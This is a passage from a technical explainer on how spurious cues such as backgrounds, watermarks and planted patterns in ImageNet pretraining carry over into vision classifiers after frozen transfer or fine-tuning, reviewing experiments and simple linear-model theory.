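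The pretrained networks relied on backgrounds less than the networks trained on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the difference came from ImageNet's finer classes, which might force a network to rely on the object, or from its larger number of training pictures. Finer classes helped slightly and extra pictures even less, so most of the difference remains unexplained. When the networks were tested on backgrounds alone, some of the gap may have come from the wider choice of answers, since a network with 1,000 classes can label an empty beach "seashore".

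The average drop of 6 to 14 points also obscures how badly networks handle some combinations of object and background. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. Few users would search for such a background, but some backgrounds misled a network on many objects. One taken from an insect photograph made a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes answer "insect" for 52% of the other objects pasted onto it.

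Training on pictures that randomly recombined objects and backgrounds largely removed the network's reliance on backgrounds. It raised accuracy on objects with random backgrounds by 17.3 points and cut accuracy on backgrounds alone to 15%, barely above chance. The network also did worse on unaltered photographs, where the background had been useful. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use context too, for instance when an object is blurred. Whether a developer should give up that accuracy depends on whether objects will keep their usual surroundings in the new task.

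### Backgrounds in newer networks

Xiao and colleagues found that the more accurate ImageNet networks they compared were better at classifying a background alone, but also lost less accuracy when the background changed. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) ran the same background-swap test on larger networks, many of them trained on far bigger datasets. Every network still lost between 2.9 and 10.4 points of accuracy. CLIP lost about 4 points, only slightly less than the 5.2 lost by a ResNet-50.

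SWAG, a Meta backbone trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, had the largest loss. Its medium-sized version lost 10.4 points when the backbone was frozen and only a new head was trained on ImageNet, compared with 4.4 points when every layer was trained on ImageNet. A larger version lost 7.3 and 2.9 points, respectively. Starting from a much larger collection of pictures therefore doesn't guarantee less reliance on backgrounds, particularly if the developer freezes the backbone. All of these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for newer backbones such as DINOv3.

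### Accompanying objects

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues show that a class can have more than one shortcut, using the example of ImageNet's volleyball class, where both the background and an object that often appears with the ball are shortcuts. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, has only one shortcut, so a method that works there might fail on photographs with several.

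Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to test this. Each picture has a car in the middle, a street or country background behind it, and another object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell "urban" cars (sedans and hatchbacks, for example) from "country" cars (such as trucks and vans). In the training set, the background matches the car 95% of the time, and so does the object, independently of the background. Both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither in 0.25%. When the background and the object indicate the same type of car, that type is correct 361 times out of 362.

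A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way scored 97.6% on pictures mixed in those proportions. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was unusual, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. With both unusual, it was right about 28% of the time, while guessing between the two answers would be right 50% of the time, so the surroundings usually influenced its answer more than the car did.

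Standard remedies often reduced one shortcut and strengthened the other. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' training method puts extra weight on the group with the highest error and needs a label for the cue in each training picture. When Li and colleagues gave it labels for the accompanying object only, the loss from an unusual object fell from 11.0 points to 0.5, but the loss from an unusual background rose from 15.4 to 31.4. With labels for the background only, the background loss shrank, but the object loss more than doubled. Both losses fell when the method had both sets of labels.

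This makes sense if the network starts relying on the next easiest cue once training stops rewarding the first. The order in which it learns the cues also matters. After one pass through the training images, an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the accompanying object 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%.

Some methods try to find the shortcut without labels, and this change in what the network relies on can mislead them. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the pictures the first network got wrong. When the first network was trained for one pass through the data, the final network relied less on backgrounds than an ordinary network did and slightly more on accompanying objects. With two passes, the result reversed, and the accuracy lost to an unusual background rose to 23.3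 points.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this side effect puzzling and says the field lacks a theory of when it occurs. It also notes that real data contain several shortcuts and that any set of corrective edits covers only some. UrbanCars is an extreme case, with two artificial cues that each match the correct label 95% of the time. Li and colleagues' work on watermarks shows that the effect is much weaker on ImageNet itself.

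### The watermark on the cartons

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Li and colleagues found that the watermarks name carton factories or people to contact there, so the photographs are probably sellers' pictures from the web. None of the 50 carton photographs in the validation set has a watermark, and ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

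To measure the effect, Li and colleagues printed a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, over the middle of every validation photograph. On the resulting test set, ImageNet-W, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the networks they tested. The wording of the watermark didn't have to match the training pictures, which suggests that the networks respond to the presence of such writing, not its content.

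A watermark also covers part of the object, which could lower accuracy even if the network doesn't use the watermark as a shortcut. Another of their experiments suggests that this explains little of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. They froze the backbone and trained two new heads on ImageNet, one on ordinary photographs and one on photographs with watermarks added at random. On ImageNet-W, accuracy fell by 25.4 points with the first head and by only 5.8 with the second. Since both heads used the same backbone, it must still have captured most of the information about the object despite the watermark.

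The watermark affected every network in the comparison, though newer and larger ones lost much less accuracy. All rows of the table after the first cover large vision transformers related to the Swin Transformer. The figures are percentage points.

| Network | Overall accuracy lost | Carton accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 26.7 | 40 |
| Transformer, ImageNet labels | 6.1 | 34 |
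| MAE (learns by filling in hidden patches of ImageNet pictures), then fine-tuned with labels | 4.4 | 22 |
| SWAG, frozen, with an ImageNet head | 5.7 | 6 |
| SWAG, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 3.2 | 20 |
| CLIP, no training on ImageNet | 4.5 | 12 |

Each of the 50 carton photographs counts for two percentage points, so the smaller gains depend on very few pictures. Still, SWAG's carton gain was larger after full fine-tuning at all three model sizes that Li and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on ImageNet made SWAG less dependent on backgrounds but also seems to have led it to use the watermark.

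CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, but its accuracy on cartons also rose when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP. A developer who replaces ImageNet weights with CLIP would probably get a weaker form of the same bias, because ImageNet and LAION both came from the web.

On ImageNet, suppressing one shortcut had only small effects on the others. Li and colleagues trained new heads on a frozen ResNet-50, using pictures altered to weaken a single cue. Repainting the textures and changing the backgrounds each raised the carton gain from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs out of 50. Repainting also increased the loss from swapped backgrounds, from 5.2 to 5.7 points. Several of these changes are too small to mean much on their own, and the evidence for a serious trade-off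 comes mainly from UrbanCars.

Li and colleagues' own remedy gives each kind of alteration its own head. A further classifier estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the heads accordingly. If s_d(x) is the list of class scores from the head for alteration d, the combined scores are

s(x) = Σ_d P(d | x) × s_d(x).

On the frozen ResNet-50, this reduced the watermark loss to 6.2 points and the background loss to 3.8, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. It also reduced the losses from altered texture. But a developer can only use the method for cues she already knows about, because she has to choose the alterations.

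### Testing for watermarks one feature at a time

When the watermark appeared, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, while the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by 7.6, so it did not simply relabel everything as a carton. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for other outputs that respond to the same writing.

They took 998 ImageNet photographs and made a second copy of each with seven random characters printed at a random place. They did this separately for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and for digits. They then ran the plain and marked pictures through 20 pretrained architectures, from AlexNet to recent transformers, and recorded how strongly each output responded. For each output, A is the AUC for telling marked pictures from plain ones. Their score is

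d = max(A, 1 − A).

If an output is higher for the marked picture in 94% of random pairs of one marked and one plain picture, it has A = 0.94 and d = 0.94. If it is lower in 94% of them, it has A = 0.06 and also d = 0.94. Both responses matter when a developer reuses the features, because text that lowers a feature raises the score if the head of the leaf app gives that feature a negative weight. The lowest possible d is 0.5, which means the values don't separate marked pictures from plain ones.

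The score compares the watermark's effect with the ordinary variation between photographs. A watermark might shift a feature slightly in every photograph and still leave d near 0.5, because the feature varies much more from one photograph to another. A low score therefore doesn't rule out an effect.

Chinese characters produced by far the clearest responses. They raised the output for "carton" and also for classes with no natural connection to writing, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", while lowering some other outputs. For the other scripts and for digits, the most responsive classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", which is reasonable because such objects usually have text on them.

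Nearly all of the networks had some sensitive outputs, and GoogLeNet had 285 out of 1,000. Bykov and colleagues don't state how high d had to be for an output to count as sensitive, so that number is hard to compare with other results. The 285 outputs respond to the writing but don't necessarily cause classification errors, because an output can rise with every watermark and still stay below the output for the correct class.

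### Carrying the watermark into a new classifier

A developer who reuses a backbone discards those 1,000 outputs, so the features behind them matter more. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each have several features with d above 0.95. Bykov and colleagues froze DenseNet-161, whose backbone outputs about 2,200 features, and trained a new head to recognise the 256 object categories in the Caltech-256 dataset. Some of the new outputs separated watermarked pictures from unmarked ones, although the new task did not involve the watermark.

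They then ranked the features by d for Chinese characters and trained new heads without the most sensitive ones. If S is the set of discarded features, the score for class k becomes

s_k = Σ_{j not in S} w_kj × z_j + b_k,

where z_j is the value of feature j and w_kj is its weight. Discarding just 0.5% of the features, or about 11 of them, markedly reduced the new outputs' sensitivity to the watermark. Discarding up to 10%, about 220 features, had no significant effect on accuracy. The remaining features apparently held enough of the same information about objects for the new head to make up the loss.

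This is easy to try because the developer only has to refit the last layer. But she needs to know which cue to test for, and a ranking for Chinese characters may miss features that respond to other unwanted patterns, such as chain-link fences or tennis balls. Bykov and colleagues tested the remedy on one network and one target dataset. They measured how well the outputs separated marked pictures from plain ones, but did not measure how many Caltech-256 pictures the classifier got wrong when a watermark was present.

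A more selective approach keeps every feature and removes one direction from the whole list. If h is the list and v is a direction of length 1 that separates pictures with the cue from pictures without it, the corrected list is

h′ = h − (v · h) v.

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests many ways of choosing the direction v on frozen CLIP, SigLIP (a Google model that also learned from images and text) and DINOv2. Its test sets include ImageNet-W. It also measures "collateral damage", meaning changes in performance on pictures that never contained the cue. A linear support vector machine, one standard way of finding v, was especially good at separating pictures with a cue from pictures without it, but removing the direction it found still caused some collateral damage. A correction for watermarks therefore also needs testing on pictures without watermarks.

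### After every layer has changed

Full fine-tuning could in principle erase a watermark feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says it remains unclear how developers can effectively mitigate shortcuts when they fine-tune a pretrained network on a smaller dataset. An earlier paper by Bykov and colleagues, *DORA*, includes a small test of whether such a feature survives fine-tuning.

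*DORA* is a method for finding unusual features without any photographs. For each feature, a program generates images that excite it as strongly as possible. The method then compares how features respond to one another's images and picks out those that differ most. In ResNet-18, the method led to a feature whose images resembled Chinese characters. This feature separated photographs marked with such characters from unmarked ones with an AUC of 0.94. The full network classified the images generated for this feature and its neighbours mostly as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom".

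*DORA* found one feature in DenseNet-121 that detects Chinese characters and another that detects Latin text. The researchers then fine-tuned every layer of the network on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays labeled for several conditions. The Latin-text feature's AUC for detecting added text was 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards. The Chinese-character feature behaved similarly, and both still stood out from the other features when the researchers ran *DORA* again.

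Chest X-rays often carry letters or tags, so a text detector inside a diagnostic network is a reasonable concern. But Bykov and colleagues measured only whether the features still detect text, not whether the text changes a diagnosis. The new head may give these features almost no weight. Fine-tuning may also have left them unchanged because they did no harm on the training X-rays.

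## Why a cue can survive adaptation to a new task

The text detectors in DenseNet-121 still worked after Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on chest X-rays. This can happen because gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights to lower the error on the training images, so a response that doesn't affect that error can remain unchanged.

What happens to an inherited cue therefore depends largely on whether the target data contain it. If the cue never appears, nothing in the new training corrects the network's old response to it. If it appears and correlates with a label, the pretrained features make that correlation easy to learn.

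### When the target data lack the cue

Salman and colleagues explain the uncorrected response with their linear classifier, w · x. Gradient descent takes a picture, compares the prediction with the label, and changes the weights by a small step:

w ← w − η × e × x.

Here η is the learning rate, which scales each step, and e is the error. In logistic regression, e is the predicted probability minus the correct label. Since e is a single number, each step changes w by a multiple of the picture x. After any number of steps, the total change in w is a weighted sum of the target pictures. If a pattern v is orthogonal to all of them, meaning v · x = 0 for each one, training doesn't change the response w · v.

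For example, a pretrained classifier might have weights w = (1, 0, 2), where the third weight is its response to a watermark. The target data are two pictures without watermarks, (1, 1, 0) with label 1 and (1, −1, 0) with label 0, and the error is the score minus the label. The classifier scores both pictures 1, so only the second needs correcting. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first correction subtracts 0.1 × (1, −1, 0) and gives w = (0.9, 0.1, 2). Training ends at (0.5, 0.5, 2), which matches both labels exactly and leaves the watermark weight at 2.

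The third weight is still 2. If a watermark appears on the second picture, making it (1, −1, 1), the score is 2 when it should be 0. Training from weights of (0, 0, 0) would have ended at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is just as accurate on the target data and ignores watermarks. The two classifiers differ only because they started from different weights, and they give the same results on any matched test.

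Salman and colleagues assume that there are fewer target pictures than numbers in each picture, which guarantees that some directions are orthogonal to every target picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so at least 150,208 independent directions are orthogonal to all 320 of the orchard developer's training photographs. A real watermark won't be orthogonal to every leaf photograph, though, because it covers pixels where the leaves also vary. The argument then applies only to the part of the watermark's pattern that no combination of leaf photographs can reproduce.

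Weight decay, a common addition to training, erodes what is left. It shrinks every weight slightly at every step, whatever the pictures contain. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the value Salman and colleagues used when training on ImageNet, each step multiplies the watermark weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.99995. After 1,000 steps, the weight is

2 × 0.99995^1000 ≈ 1.90.

Halving the weight would take almost 14,000 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, speeds this up about tenfold at its usual setting of 0.9, so the weight would fall to about 1.21 in 1,000 steps. But 1,000 steps is a long run for a small dataset. With 320 photographs in batches of 32, it means 100 passes through the set. One of Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, on 970 photographs, took only about 100 steps, with a lower learning rate and weaker decay. By the same arithmetic,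 decay would have removed less than 0.1% of an unused weight in that run.

### Why a frozen backbone keeps the cue

In frozen transfer, the head is new and contains no leftover watermark weight. The cue survives because the backbone's features still respond to it.

A cue can survive adaptation when one feature responds to two different things. Suppose a warehouse wants to find photographs that show a box, and one unit in the downloaded backbone responds to both boxes and watermarks, as might happen after training on ImageNet's cartons. None of the warehouse's training photographs has a watermark, so the unit is a good sign of a box in them, and the new head gives it a weight of 3.

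Then someone submits a photograph of a folded blanket. Its logit, the score before conversion to a probability, is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1) ≈ 0.27 that there is a box. If the same photograph has a watermark that raises the unit's output by 0.8, the logit becomes

−1 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.4,

and the probability rises to 0.80. The weight of 3 was right for every training photograph. The head receives one number from this unit and can't tell from that number alone whether a box or a watermark produced it.

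A unit that fires only for watermarks would do less harm here. Each training step changes a head weight by η × e × (the unit's output), and this unit's output is zero on every training photograph, so its weight stays at its starting value. PyTorch's default starting weights for a head with 2,048 inputs lie between about −0.022 and 0.022, so a rise of 0.8 in the unit's output would shift the logit by less than 0.02. When the target data lack the cue, the greater risk comes from features that respond to the cue and are also used by the new task.

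A network described as "frozen" may not be completely fixed. Salman and colleagues froze the weights but let the network update its batch-normalisation statistics, running averages that many networks use to rescale each unit's output. Suppose a unit's output varies half as much on the target data as it did on ImageNet. After the update, the network divides by a number half as large, so a watermark that used to raise the unit's rescaled output by 0.8 now raises it by 1.6.

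### When the target data contain the cue

If the orchard developer's scab photographs have captions and the healthy ones don't, both the spots and the captions predict the label. A head trained on frozen features will tend to use whichever cue those features represent more strongly. Each gradient step changes the weight of feature j by η × e × z_j, where η is the learning rate, e is the error and z_j is the feature's value. That changes the score of the same picture by η × e × z_j². If captions produce a value of 0.8 and scab spots a value of 0.1, the caption feature corrects the score 64 times as fast. Once it has removed most of the error, little error remains to train the weight of the spot feature.

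For networks in which every layer trains, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar effect. They study diagonal linear networks, a simplified model in which each input has its own chain of two weights, and the product of the two is that input's coefficient in the score. When the target data are scarce, many sets of coefficients fit them perfectly. Gradient descent ends at the set with the lowest penalty, and the penalty can depend on pretraining. In one limiting case it is

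penalty = Σ β_j² / |p_j|,

where p_j is the coefficient that input j had after pretraining and β_j is its new one. A large p_j makes the input cheap to reuse.

Suppose the pretrained coefficients were 4 for the caption and 1 for the spots. The two always appear together in the scab photographs, at equal strength, and their new coefficients have to add up to 1. The penalty is lowest when the new coefficients are 0.8 for the caption and 0.2 for the spots. A scabbed leaf without a caption then scores 0.2 instead of 1. If pretraining had made the spots the stronger input, the coefficients would be reversed, so the same mechanism can also protect a network from a shortcut.

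Pretraining doesn't always have this influence. In two of the four regimes that Anguita and colleagues describe, the penalty doesn't depend on what the network learned before. The balance between early and late layers helps determine which regime applies. If the early weights are relatively large before pretraining, the network reuses its old features with little change. If they are smaller, it can refine those features and select the few it needs. If they are much smaller, it loses the benefit of pretraining.

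An experiment tested the idea by pretraining ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, and fine-tuning it on the other two. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy on the new classes, although the results for different amounts of shrinking didn't follow a consistent order. The experiment didn't measure reliance on a misleading cue, and ResNets have several components that the theory leaves out.

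At least one comparison of real networks goes against the idea that pretraining makes a spurious cue easier to learn. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measured how much transformers rely on where things appear in an image. Fine-tuned networks relied on position slightly less than networks trained from scratch on the same data. One speculative explanation in the paper is that pretrained networks already use position in ways that are hard to adapt to a new dataset. A pretrained feature may be of little use if the new cue takes a different form.

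More target data should also weaken the effect of pretraining. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) develops a theory of very wide networks in which pretraining helps most when target data are scarce and the two tasks are similar. With enough target data, what the network learned from the source task can interfere with the new one, and training from scratch works better.

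### When the cue is present but irrelevant

Captions might also appear equally often on healthy and scabbed leaves, so that the cue is present in the target data but predicts nothing. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, found that even then, training isn't guaranteed to remove the old response.

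Their network starts fine-tuning with its pretrained coefficients. In the limit they study, the penalty on the final coefficients depends on which inputs the network used in pretraining and with which sign, not on whether those inputs are useful now. The penalty is 2 for giving a coefficient of 2 to an input that pretraining didn't use, 0 for keeping a coefficient of 2 that was already positive, and 4 for turning that coefficient into −2. Declèves and colleagues use the term "inherited false positives" for inputs that the network used in pretraining but that are useless for the new task.

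If the labels have no noise and there are enough examples, the data alone determine the right coefficients, and the false positives disappear. With noisy labels, the developer has to stop training early to avoid fitting the noise. Declèves and colleagues prove that a well-timed stop recovers every useful input and adds no new false positives, but inherited ones may remain. In general, a larger dataset doesn't guarantee their removal. An explicit penalty on all coefficients would remove them.

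However, what remains of the cue after fine-tuning may be small. The proven limit on the coefficients' total error halves when the number of examples quadruples. The proof also assumes that the inputs vary independently, which the features of real photographs don't. A developer who replaces the head is closer to the set-up of Anguita and colleagues, whose network starts fine-tuning with an output of zero.

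### How far the layers move in full fine-tuning

With two layers, training can change the score for a pattern even when the pattern is orthogonal to all the target pictures. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analysed a network whose backbone and head are both linear. The backbone B turns an image x into features Bx, and the head v gives the score v · Bx. Each training picture changes B only along the direction of that picture, so if a pattern u is orthogonal to all the target pictures, its features Bu stay the same. But its score, v · Bu, can still change because training also changes v.

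The earlier example shows the difference if the backbone computes one feature, b · x, with b starting at (1, 0, 2), and the head multiplies that feature by a, starting at 1. The initial response to the watermark is again 2. Training on the same two pictures in very small steps keeps a² minus the squared length of b constant and ends with a ≈ 0.84 and b ≈ (0.59, 0.59, 2). The backbone's weight on the watermark is still 2, but the response has fallen to 0.84 × 2 ≈ 1.68. If the first picture's label were 3 instead of 1, the head would have to grow, and the response would rise to about 2.91. Training can therefore weaken or strengthen the response to a cue that never appears in the target data.

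Kumar and colleagues studied a more general problem with fine-tuning, which changes the features of the target pictures and adjusts the head to fit them. The features of unfamiliar pictures stay the same, so the head then fits them less well. Across ten shifted tests, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and frozen transfer 66.2%, although full fine-tuning was ahead on matched tests, 85.1% to 82.9%. Fitting the head first and then training every layer gave the best average on both, with 85.7% on matched tests and 68.9% on shifted ones. The size of each step in the backbone depends on the remaining error, so the backbone changes little when the head already fits the data.

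They checked this explanation on Living-17, a set of 17 animal categories in which the training pictures might show black bears while the shifted test pictures might show polar bears. For each picture, they measured how far the features at the output of a ResNet-50 backbone had moved.

| | Matched pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0188 | 0.0167 |
| Head first, then every layer | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

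The features of the matched pictures moved further, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%. Polar bears share fur, legs and outdoor light with the bears in the training set, so most of the changes training makes to the features of one kind of bear also affect the other. A printed watermark has less in common with an animal, so its features might move less, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test one.

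Fitting the head first reduced the movement of the pretrained features by a factor of about 17 or more. Kumar and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one if the pretrained features are good. With a weaker backbone, full fine-tuning also did better than frozen transfer on the shifted test, 71% to 66%. The gentler method could be a drawback when the network has inherited a bias, because it probably preserves a watermark detector along with the useful features. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats the length of the head-only stage as a way to control how much the features change. Without this stage, they change a great deal and can become distorted, and a longer stage makes the change milder.

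Kumar and colleagues measured only the backbone's output, so none of these distances separates early layers from late ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives the clearest account of why some weights move more than others. ReLU units, which are standard in image networks, output zero for any negative input. The paper models a network that has already learned all but one of the features it needs during pretraining and has one spare unit with weights close to zero.

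In Boursier and Flammarion's setup, the head learns far faster than the layer below it. The direction of a unit's weight vector determines what the unit detects. In this setup, that direction turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of the vector's length, so a unit with length 0.1 turns 100 times as fast as one with length 1. The spare unit, which has small weights, learns the missing feature while the old units, which have large weights, barely turn. If all layers learn at the same rate, the old features can change substantially.

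Every inherited feature in their model is useful to the new task. If one were a watermark detector, the same dynamics would presumably leave it in place, and its effect on the answer would depend on the weight the head learned to give it from the target data.

In the simplified model of *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), high learning rates cause substantial forgetting of pretrained features that the new task doesn't need, while low rates keep the network close to its pretrained state. A developer could try to remove a bias by raising the learning rate for the whole network, but she would also lose features that might have helped with unfamiliar pictures.

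### Where the linear argument stops being a proof

Salman and colleagues' argument is exact for a single linear layer, and Kumar and colleagues' is exact for the features of a two-layer linear network. Kumar and colleagues leave non-linear networks as an open question. Even the first layer of ResNet-50 doesn't meet the assumptions of either argument. Each filter in that layer has 147 weights (7 by 7 pixels in three colours), and the network applies it at 12,544 positions in every photograph. A single detailed picture of a leaf can supply patches that together span all 147 dimensions, so training can change a filter's response to any pattern, including the strokes of a watermark.

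A weaker version of the argument holds in deep networks. If a ReLU unit outputs zero at every position in every target image, its incoming weights receive no gradient from the task loss, and only weight decay changes them. But the layers below can still change the unit's inputs, so it may stop detecting what it used to detect.

A similar argument applies if fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output is almost a linear function of them, which researchers call lazy training. In this case, g(x), a list of how much the output for x would change with each weight, replaces the picture x. The response to a watermark stays the same if the difference between g for the marked picture and g for the plain one is orthogonal to g for every target picture. This is not guaranteed in practice, because the marked and plain pictures pass through many of the same filters as the target data.

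Lazy training is an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, and *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes that researchers generally consider it undesirable in practice. Boursier and Flammarion add that such analyses can't account for a network learning new features during fine-tuning, as real networks do. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much of a cue survives in a particular deep network. After full fine-tuning, the other architectures that Salman and colleagues tried seemed less sensitive to a planted cue than ResNet-18, which the linear argument could not have predicted.

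## Experiments that follow a cue into a new classifier

Salman and colleagues measured how much of a cue survives in a deep network, starting with a cue they planted in ImageNet and ending with patterns that were already there. Nearly all of their results come from ResNet-18.

### A yellow square on the dogs

Salman and colleagues stamped a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog photographs. They adapted the idea from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that a chosen pattern triggers a chosen answer. An attacker usually puts the pattern on random pictures and relabels them, but the researchers kept the correct labels, so the square became a spurious cue for dogs, much as the watermark is for cartons.

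They trained one network on the altered ImageNet and another on the original, then adapted both to new datasets in which the square never appeared. To measure the effect, they used the attack success rate:

ASR = P(C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y).

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, C is the classifier and T(x) is the same picture with the square added. The rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the classifier gets wrong after the square is added. Suppose a pet classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 test pictures, and adding the square makes it wrong on 180 of those 900. Its rate is 180/900, or 20%, because the 100 pictures it already got wrong don't count.

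The square also hides part of the picture, as a printed watermark does, so the rate means little until we compare it with the rate for the network pretrained on the original ImageNet. If that network's rate were 5%, planting the square would account for 15 of the 20 percentage points.

Across the target datasets, the square caused more errors in the classifiers built on the altered ImageNet when the backbone was frozen. Full fine-tuning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Salman and colleagues ran each comparison five times and report the rates in charts.

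They also varied how many dog photographs carried the square. The ImageNet network became more sensitive to the square as that number increased. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the new classifier's sensitivity had no clear relation to the number of marked photographs, and even a small share of marked photographs was enough for the bias to transfer. This may be because the effect depends on how the new head happens to use the features that respond to the square, but they didn't test that explanation. A developer can't assume that a cue is harmless because it is rare in the source data.

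Next they added the square to target pictures chosen at random across all classes, so that it didn't predict the class. This removed the bias when every layer could change, but not completely when the backbone was frozen. Some bias would remain if some features responded to both the square and something useful, like the unit that responded to both boxes and watermarks.

Salman and colleagues also repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with several other standard architectures. The bias transferred in all of them when the backbone was frozen, but they seemed more robust than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning. The main experiments used ResNet-18, so the effect after full fine-tuning may be much weaker in the networks that developers now choose.

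### People beside dogs, and age tied to gender

Yellow squares stamped on photographs are an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues tested a more natural one, the presence of people. They used COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, to train two networks to tell cats from dogs. In one network's source dataset, people appeared with every dog but with none of the cats. The other's source dataset had no people. The researchers then adapted both networks to 485 new cat pictures and 485 new dog pictures, none of which included people.

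The network from the first dataset still responded strongly to people in test pictures after both frozen transfer and full fine-tuning. The original network from the second dataset was also slightly sensitive to people, although its training pictures contained none. Salman and colleagues suspect that it was responding to objects that often appear alongside people. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from those objects rather than from the people themselves.

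In the cat and dog experiment, the target data contained no people, so they could not correct the bias. The experiment with the CelebA celebrity portraits also tested target data that did contain the cue. The task was to tell old faces from young ones. The biased source dataset had 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, so a network that called every man old and every woman young would be right 80% of the time. An unbiased source dataset had 2,500 portraits from each of the four groups.

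Each of the three target datasets had 10,000 portraits. One contained only women, one was 80% women and one was half women. In all three, half the women were young, as were half the men in the two datasets that included them. Gender therefore gave no information about age and could not help a network predict it.

After adapting to the portraits of women alone, the network from the biased source was still more likely to classify a man as old and a woman as young. Adding men to the target data didn't fix this bias.

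Salman and colleagues are inconsistent about the proportion of men in the target dataset. The main text and the chart's caption both put it at 50%, but the appendix says the same chart shows the dataset with 80% women. The conclusion doesn't depend on which is right, because the appendix also covers all three datasets with both frozen transfer and full fine-tuning, and in every case the network from the biased source was more sensitive to gender than the one from the unbiased source. The mix did affect whether the sensitivity favoured men or women.

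Balanced target data and full fine-tuning together removed the network's reliance on the yellow square but not the link between gender and age. Salman and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that ignoring the square doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas the features that separate men from women, such as hair and skin, also carry information about age. However, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports that suitable target data can correct an inherited bias.

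### Fences, tennis balls and hats

In both of those experiments, Salman and colleagues made the bias stronger than normal. A developer who downloads ImageNet weights gets whatever biases the ordinary photographs produced, so the researchers also looked for patterns that go with an ImageNet class and are easy to draw over a picture. They chose a chain pattern for "chainlink fence", a yellow circle for "tennis ball" and a hat for "cowboy hat". Adding any of these to ImageNet pictures shifted an ordinary ImageNet network's answers towards the matching class.

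They then adapted the network to CIFAR-10, which has no class for fences, tennis balls or hats, and drew each pattern over all 10,000 test pictures. These are split evenly among ten classes, so a network that ignores the pattern should give each answer about equally often. The networks trained from scratch came close to that, but those adapted from ImageNet gave some answers far too often, whether or not the backbone was frozen.

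The fence pattern also skewed the answers of adapted networks on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow circle skewed them on datasets of aircraft, birds and scenes and on CIFAR-100. In each case, the networks trained from scratch were unaffected.

This is the most realistic of their experiments, but it lacks the control that made the yellow-square experiment convincing. Here, that control would be a network trained on ImageNet without the fence photographs. The adapted networks may have learned to respond to chain patterns from those photographs, or ImageNet features may respond more to any large, sharp pattern than features learned from tiny CIFAR-10 pictures do. The ImageNet network's answers shifted to the fence class in particular, which gives the first explanation some support. An even spread of answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can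 make many mistakes and still choose every class equally often.

The experiment shows that adapted networks are sensitive to the fence pattern, but users don't normally submit pictures of frogs with fences drawn over them. The experiment doesn't measure how often the pattern causes mistakes in a working system, which depends on how often people take pictures through fences.

### Weakness to small perturbations

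The cues so far are all visible to a person. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a backbone also passes on a weakness to adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image designed to fool a network.

They compared three versions of ResNet-18 on seven datasets. The table covers five of these, including one they made from noisy images of the 26 letters. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the percent accuracy under a weak attack.

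| Target data | From scratch | Frozen transfer | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 / 40.2 | 86.5 / 3.4 | 89.8 / 15.7 |
| Flowers | 61.3 / 56.0 | 88.0 / 8.2 | 92.0 / 27.9 |
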